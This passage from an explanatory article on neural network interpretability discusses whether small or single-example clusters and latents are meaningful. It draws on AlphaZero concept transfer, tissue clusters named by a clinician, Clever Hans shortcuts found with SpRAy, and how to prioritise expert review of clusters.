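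Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people who didn't know where each text came from to compare 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so the failures mostly came from the latents.

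This matters for rare concepts because a latent can fire rarely without responding to anything rare. If a latent fires on only one pattern, its firing frequency is the pattern's frequency multiplied by the latent's sensitivity. A latent that fires on 5% of the occurrences of a pattern found in one token in 10,000 will fire on one token in 200,000. Someone who sees only those few examples might report a rare concept when the latent has picked up an arbitrary part of a common one. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

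How often this happens among the rarest latents is unknown. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 examples of each latent from two million tokens, which excludes latents that fire on fewer than about one token in 133,000. They acknowledge that this may miss important rare features. Among the latents they kept, sensitivity had almost no relation to firing frequency.

The method can still help someone who has only one example. A single example doesn't show which parts of the text the language model should preserve, so the researcher should ask for varied texts and read them. If the latent fires on seven of ten new texts, whatever those seven share and the other three lack is a much better clue to its meaning than the original example. If it fires on none, either the latent is insensitive or the language model preserved the wrong parts of the text.

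### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Someone can also learn a concept well enough to apply it without being able to name it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used this to look for new ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Their method compares the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences that it had considered. It looks for a direction *v* with as few active entries as possible such that, at every step *t*,

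*v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup>

where *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the activations in the preferred and worse sequences. Schut and colleagues note that some of these directions apply to only one chess position, which makes them the chess counterpart of a singleton.

They therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They found other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more on the concept than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

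Choosing a suitable student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and testing whether the concepts were new to human play removed 27.1% of the remainder, which left fewer than 2%. Some of the rejected candidates may have been ideas that the earlier versions already knew, rather than accidents. Teaching can test a concept that has no name, but it needs more than one example. A direction that fits a single position can never pass, because there is no second position on which to test the student.

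Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They solved 13 of 52 at first, and 24 of 51 new puzzles from the same concepts after studying AlphaZero's solutions. One player went from solving none of 12 to five of 12, and another only from six of 16 to seven of 15. Of the 13 concepts tested, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If studying had no effect, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time.

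This is encouraging, but unlike the experiment with the artificial student, the grandmaster study had no comparison group taught with random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for complicated and surprising moves in general, although they think top players are less prone to this. They also concede that it is unclear exactly what two of their example puzzles have in common. The players could add judgements missing from the scores, for example that a move was clever or "not natural", but these did not settle what the concept was.

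### What a clinician added to tissue clusters

In other fields, an expert may recognise a cluster immediately. In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict from images of tumour tissue whether the tumour is linked to human papillomavirus (HPV). They cut each image into small tiles and grouped the tiles into ten clusters by their activations. A clinician matched five of the clusters to known kinds of tissue: two forms of carcinoma, two kinds of supporting tissue, and inflammation.

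A person without medical training could have seen that the tiles in each cluster looked alike, but not that one cluster showed a form of cancer already associated with HPV. Each of the two carcinoma clusters also had the same appearance in two outside image collections, which makes their names much more convincing than the untested interpretations of the Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary clusters.

However, Qin and colleagues chose the five clusters for their consistent appearance and clear identity, so these examples don't show how often an expert can name a cluster. There were also only ten clusters, so each held a tenth of the tiles on average, and the reviewer could look at the most typical examples. The names of the two carcinoma clusters include their HPV status, which the researchers say people can't reliably judge from routine tissue images, so that part of the names must come from something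 besides the tiles' appearance. The HPV status may well be correct, but including it shows how easily background knowledge becomes part of a description.

An expert can say whether a pattern is known and whether it would make sense for the network to use it, but not whether the network actually uses it. Unfamiliar patterns are even harder to interpret, because the expert may have no word for them or may use the closest familiar word instead.

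### Reviewing small clusters blind

Experts know many patterns, so they can find a plausible explanation for almost any small group. Suppose a chemist can recognise 200 patterns, each found independently in 5% of molecules. A random molecule will have about ten of them, so the chemist can almost always find a pattern to explain a cluster of one. A random pair will share at least one pattern 39% of the time, and a random group of three will do so 2.5% of the time. If each pattern occurs in 20% of molecules instead, even a random group of three will share one about 80% of the time.

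The remedy is to mix in random clusters and not tell the expert which are which. Qin and colleagues mention no such comparison in their account of the clinician's review. The check by Tian and colleagues is a good model, since about a fifth of their texts were real examples and a fifth came from unrelated latents. For small clusters, a review could work like this:

1. Make random groups with the same number of independent examples as the real clusters, choosing inputs that are about as unusual.
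2. Make further groups of the same size from well-understood concepts.
3. Shuffle all the groups and hide the network's predictions.
4. Ask the expert to describe what each group shares or to answer "no pattern".
5. Give each description to a second person, who uses it to pick out new members from a mixed set of inputs.

Suppose the expert describes a pattern in 15 of 20 real clusters and in five of 20 random groups. About five of the 15 descriptions may then be of patterns the expert would have found just as easily in a random group. If the expert instead describes a pattern in 13 of the random groups, the descriptions of the real clusters are almost no evidence that those clusters are meaningful. The well-understood groups show whether the expert can recognise a real pattern from so few examples. If the expert misses most of them, an answer of "no pattern" is only weak evidence against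 a cluster.

To review just one cluster, a researcher can hide it among 19 random groups and ask an expert which group is the most meaningful. An expert who guessed would pick the real cluster 5% of the time. This test is reasonable for a cluster of three, but for a singleton the expert would be choosing the most interesting of 20 single molecules, and that choice may have nothing to do with why the network separated one of them.

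The expert's description of a singleton is more useful as a search term. If the chemist suggests "positively charged, with bromine", the researcher can look for other molecules with both features and for molecules with only one, and see which ones the network places near the original.

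## What is lost when small clusters are thrown away

A small cluster can be the only visible sign that a network relies on a shortcut or fails on a rare kind of input. Either problem may barely affect overall accuracy, so a researcher who discards the cluster may never discover the problem. However, reviewing small clusters takes expert time, and most of them may be accidental.

### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

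Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a photograph and applies a linear rule to the summary. Their test scores for horses were almost the same, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

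The Fisher vector classifier had learned to recognise a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. Researchers had used this collection of photographs as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tag.

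A filter that removes infrequent clusters could discard even a concept that appears in a fifth of a class's images. About ten of 50 randomly chosen horse photographs would show the tag. If the tag filled one segment at each of ACE's three levels of detail, its cluster would pass ACE's filter only if at least 17 of the 50 photographs showed the tag, which would happen about 1% of the time.

### How Spectral Relevance Analysis works

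Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag by looking at explanations of single predictions. That takes too long for a whole dataset, so they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the explanations:

1. Compute a relevance map for each photograph in a class, showing how much each pixel contributed to the class score. The method starts with the score and shares it out backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so a unit with a share of 6 whose inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the score.
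2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Connect each map to the *k* maps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* records which maps are connected, and *D* records how many connections each map has. The number of eigenvalues of *L* that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few connections between them, so the researcher looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
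5. Assign the maps to groups and inspect the groups that stand apart.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the method found four groups of horse photographs. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it relied on the tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. The tag fell in different grid cells in the two formats, so the method split one shortcut into two smaller groups. A minimum cluster size is more likely to remove each of these than a single group containing both.

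SpRAy also has a minimum group size. With 300 photographs, *k* is about six, so every map is connected to at least six others. A group therefore needs at least seven members to separate completely.

The method found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected relevance maps from all 20 categories by hand. A small cluster of aeroplane photographs had high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the space above and below each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane.

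To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky-blue strips lowered it much less. Adding plain strips of a suitable colour to photographs without aeroplanes raised the score. The network did not depend mainly on the strips, but this partial shortcut could cause false detections when a camera points at an empty sky.

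### Why explanations can reveal more than activations

Activations include patterns that later layers don't use, whereas a relevance map shows only what contributed to a particular output. Two horse photographs may share little except a tag in one corner, which covers too few pixels to make the photographs look alike. But if the classifier relies on the tag, their relevance maps will be nearly the same. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs rather than their relevance maps, they found one large group with no sign of the tag.

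Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested whether activations could reveal a shortcut. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the result. They then scored each aeroplane image by how far its activations lay from the average along the direction of greatest variation. The scores picked out the patched images no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.5). In a second version, they put the patch on images from all classes and relabelled them as aeroplanes, and the same scores identified these images perfectly. An aeroplane with a small patch still looks like an aeroplane, so its activations don't stand out from the rest of its class as those of a frog labelled as an aeroplane do.

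This was only one simple way of scoring outliers, and Anders and colleagues tested SpRAy on different data. They made ten sets of handwritten digits, coloured a fifth of the images of one digit in each, and trained a network on each set. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured digits from the white ones in six of the ten. But relevance maps can miss a shortcut too. SpRAy showed no sign of the shortcut for the digit 8, although that network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they had the same colour.

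Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compared relevance and activations more directly. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations, calculates how much each unit in a hidden layer contributed to a prediction. It then describes the typical patterns of contributions for each class as a mixture of several bell curves:

*p*(*ν*) = Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub> *N*(*ν*; μ<sub>*i*</sub>, Σ<sub>*i*</sub>)

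Here *ν* is the list of contributions for one input. Each bell curve *N* represents one typical strategy, such as recognising a flamingo standing in water. It has a centre μ<sub>*i*</sub>, a spread Σ<sub>*i*</sub> and a weight λ<sub>*i*</sub>. An input with a low value of *p* is an outlier. Comparing it with the nearest centre shows which units contributed more or less than usual.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on groups of eight related animal classes, such as different kinds of cat, and fitted one bell curve to each class. Coverage is the share of new images assigned to the right class, where guessing would give 12.5%. The outlier score is the AUC for recognising images from the other classes, where guessing would give 50%.

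| Network | Coverage, relevance | Coverage, average activation | Outliers, relevance | Outliers, average activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 56.4% | 24.8% | 70.9% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.5% | 41.6% | 78.8% | 60.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71.3% | 36.1% | 82.8% | 60.2% |

Relevance did much better for all three networks. But the outliers in this test came from whole classes with many images each, so the scores don't measure how well the method would find a rare pattern within a class.

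The method also has trouble describing a small group because, as Dreyer and colleagues note, estimates of the spread become unstable with few examples. In a layer with 512 units, describing the spread of one bell curve takes 131,328 separate numbers, but three images can vary along at most two directions. The method may therefore flag three unusual images as outliers, but it can't fit a reliable bell curve to them.

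### What turned up in ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to inspect one by one, so Anders and colleagues ranked them by how clearly their relevance maps fell into separate groups. They then manually judged which of 103 classes contained a likely shortcut. Among the 20 highest-scoring classes, the ranking predicted well which ones had shortcuts. Among the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random classes, it did little better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a likely shortcut.

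The groups they found varied a lot in size and in how much they mattered:

- The "laptop" class had a large group of almost identical pictures of a laptop lid, drawn from the same angle with different patterns printed on it.
- Some photographs of garbage trucks had the same watermark. They formed a clearly separate group, but adding the watermark to all the test images had little effect on accuracy.
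- A group in the "stole" class (a kind of shawl) showed mannequins, and the heads of the mannequins contributed to the label.
- A few other photographs of stoles had rounded corners. They also showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so the group could not reveal which of these features the network used. Adding rounded corners to all the test images had little effect.
- A jigsaw-puzzle pattern had a very strong effect. After ordinary further training, accuracy collapsed when the researchers added the pattern to every test image.

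A distinct group may also be harmless. In the "swimming trunks" class, Anders and colleagues ranked 32 groups by how much they contributed to the class's separation score. The top two contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the network used as evidence for the label, so someone who looked only at the most distinct group would have missed this shortcut.

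Large groups also need checking. For the "carton" class, Dreyer and colleagues found that the most typical pattern included a Chinese watermark across the whole image, which a review of only small groups would have missed. They also found an outlying group of images showing cats sitting in cartons, where the network used features of the cats as evidence for a carton. Discarding small groups would have removed these images. When the researchers allowed more bell curves per class, the cat images got their own curve, but the set of typical patterns became less stable.

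### How well the method finds groups of ten

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on datasets where they knew which group each image belonged to. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images in two classes and a feature that almost always matched the class. In one, 490 of 500 smiling faces had a bold watermark, and 490 of 500 unsmiling faces had a faint one. The remaining 20 images formed two rare groups of ten, which a network that relied on the watermark would misclassify.

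The next table shows how well SpRAy recovered several of these rare groups. Accuracy is the share of images in the recovered group that belonged there, and the number of correct images is calculated from it.

| Rare group | True size | Recovered size | Correct images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark square on a dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Bright square on a bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |
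| Unsmiling face with a bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Smiling face with a faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 | 58.3% |
| Cancerous tissue from the hospital with mostly healthy samples | 10 | 11 | 8 | 72.7% |

The method worked well for simple features, such as background brightness, and less well for more complex ones. It produced no usable groups when the feature was the gender of a person with blond or darker hair. Rarity was not the only difficulty. In a medical dataset of ovarian follicles, the smallest group had more than 100 images, but only 63.4% of the images in the recovered group belonged there. The feature was follicle size, and many follicles were close to the boundary between small and large.

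An accuracy of 20% is very poor for training labels, but more useful to a person deciding which images to inspect. Only 2% of the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, so the recovered group contained ten times the usual share, and someone looking through its 30 images would have seen six of the ten unsmiling faces with the watermark.

These results may still be optimistic, because Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for. They tried many settings and usually had to draw the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot. Automatic clustering, including k-means and HDBSCAN, almost never gave usable groups. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without their knowledge of the data could get the same results.

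One small group can also hide another. In the tissue data, black bars covered part of a few images, all of healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images with bars instead of separating the two hospitals, whose images had different colours. A researcher who didn't know about the hospitals might have removed the bars and stopped looking.

Delzer and Bender also tried to correct the networks, but the size of the rare groups caused a different problem. Each group had eight training images and only two validation images for choosing between versions of a corrected network. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both right, so about 25 out of 100 such networks would look perfect.

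On the smiling faces, one correction method produced a network with an average accuracy of 57.0% across the four groups when it used the groups from SpRAy, compared with 68.7% when it used the true groups. Another network from the same search would have done about as well as the one trained with the true groups, but Delzer and Bender didn't choose it because the validation images were mislabelled.

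### What a missed group can cost

The tissue data show that a network can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a rare group. The task was to recognise breast cancer that had spread to other tissue. In one version of the data, almost all the healthy samples came from one hospital and almost all the cancerous ones from another. The network classified 99.0% of the 200 validation images correctly, but the two it got wrong were the only two images from one of the rare groups.

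On a larger test set with equal numbers from all four groups, the network was 55.3% accurate on average and 9.2% accurate on the worst group. If the worst group was cancerous tissue from the hospital with mostly healthy samples, the network missed about nine in ten of those cancers. If it was healthy tissue from the other hospital, the network wrongly classified about nine in ten of those samples as cancerous.

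With the true group labels, the best correction raised average accuracy to 81.3% and accuracy on the worst group to 68.7%. It penalised the network for responding to the difference between the hospitals, although there were only eight training images from each rare group. A researcher who had discarded those images as noise could not have used this correction. A method that doesn't need group labels raised accuracy on the worst group only to 45.9%.

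Correcting the network for a known rare group can introduce errors on common images. Suppose a laboratory examines 10,000 images. If the four groups are equally common, the correction reduces errors from 4,470 to 1,870. If the groups are mixed as in the training data, only 200 images belong to the rare groups, so the correction can prevent at most 200 errors. The published averages also imply that the corrected network was right on at most 94% of the common images, so it would make about 600 errors or more on the other 9,800. The original network made no mistakes on the 196 common validation images, so the total number of errors would probably rise.

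The correction could still be worthwhile if it prevents missed cancers. A laboratory that knows about the group could also collect more images of that kind or send them to a pathologist.

### Which of 200 small clusters to review

Suppose a method returns 200 small clusters, 5% of them matter, and an expert needs half an hour to review each. The expert would spend 100 hours reviewing them all and find ten important clusters, which is ten hours of review for each important one. If only 1% mattered, it would be 50 hours for each. Either amount of time could be reasonable for a medical network and excessive for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

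If the expert has only 20 hours, the order of review matters. Size barely helps to rank clusters of one to three members, so reviewing 40 of them in order of size would find about two of the ten, the same as reviewing them in random order.

Ranking by effect on the output should work better for shortcuts, and ranking by error rate for rare inputs on which the network fails. Ranking by error rate would miss a shortcut like the copyright tag, because the classifier labelled the tagged horse images correctly. The effect sizes in the table below come from the earlier 500-unit example (1.7 standard deviations above random groups for three examples, and 1 for a singleton).

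Suppose that five of the important clusters are shortcuts on which the network makes no mistakes, and five are groups in which it gets 60% of inputs wrong. It gets 10% wrong in the unimportant clusters, and failures have no unusual effect on the output. The table gives the average number of important clusters among the 40 the expert reviews, assuming the expert recognises every important cluster among them.

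| Order of review | Found, clusters of three | Found, singletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size, or random order | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Effect on the output | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Error rate | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Top 20 by effect and top 20 by error rate | 6.9 | 4.8 |

Using both rankings more than triples the yield for clusters of three, because each ranking finds mostly clusters that the other misses. The time per important cluster falls from ten hours to about three. The improvement is smaller for singletons, since one input gives a noisy estimate of the effect and can only be right or wrong.

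The exact figures depend on these assumptions. For example, if all ten important clusters were shortcuts, ranking by error rate would do worse than a random order, because it would put them all at the bottom of the list. Both rankings also take work to prepare. Error rates require correct labels for the inputs, and measuring effects requires comparisons with random groups of the same size, although a computer can do most of that work before the expert starts.
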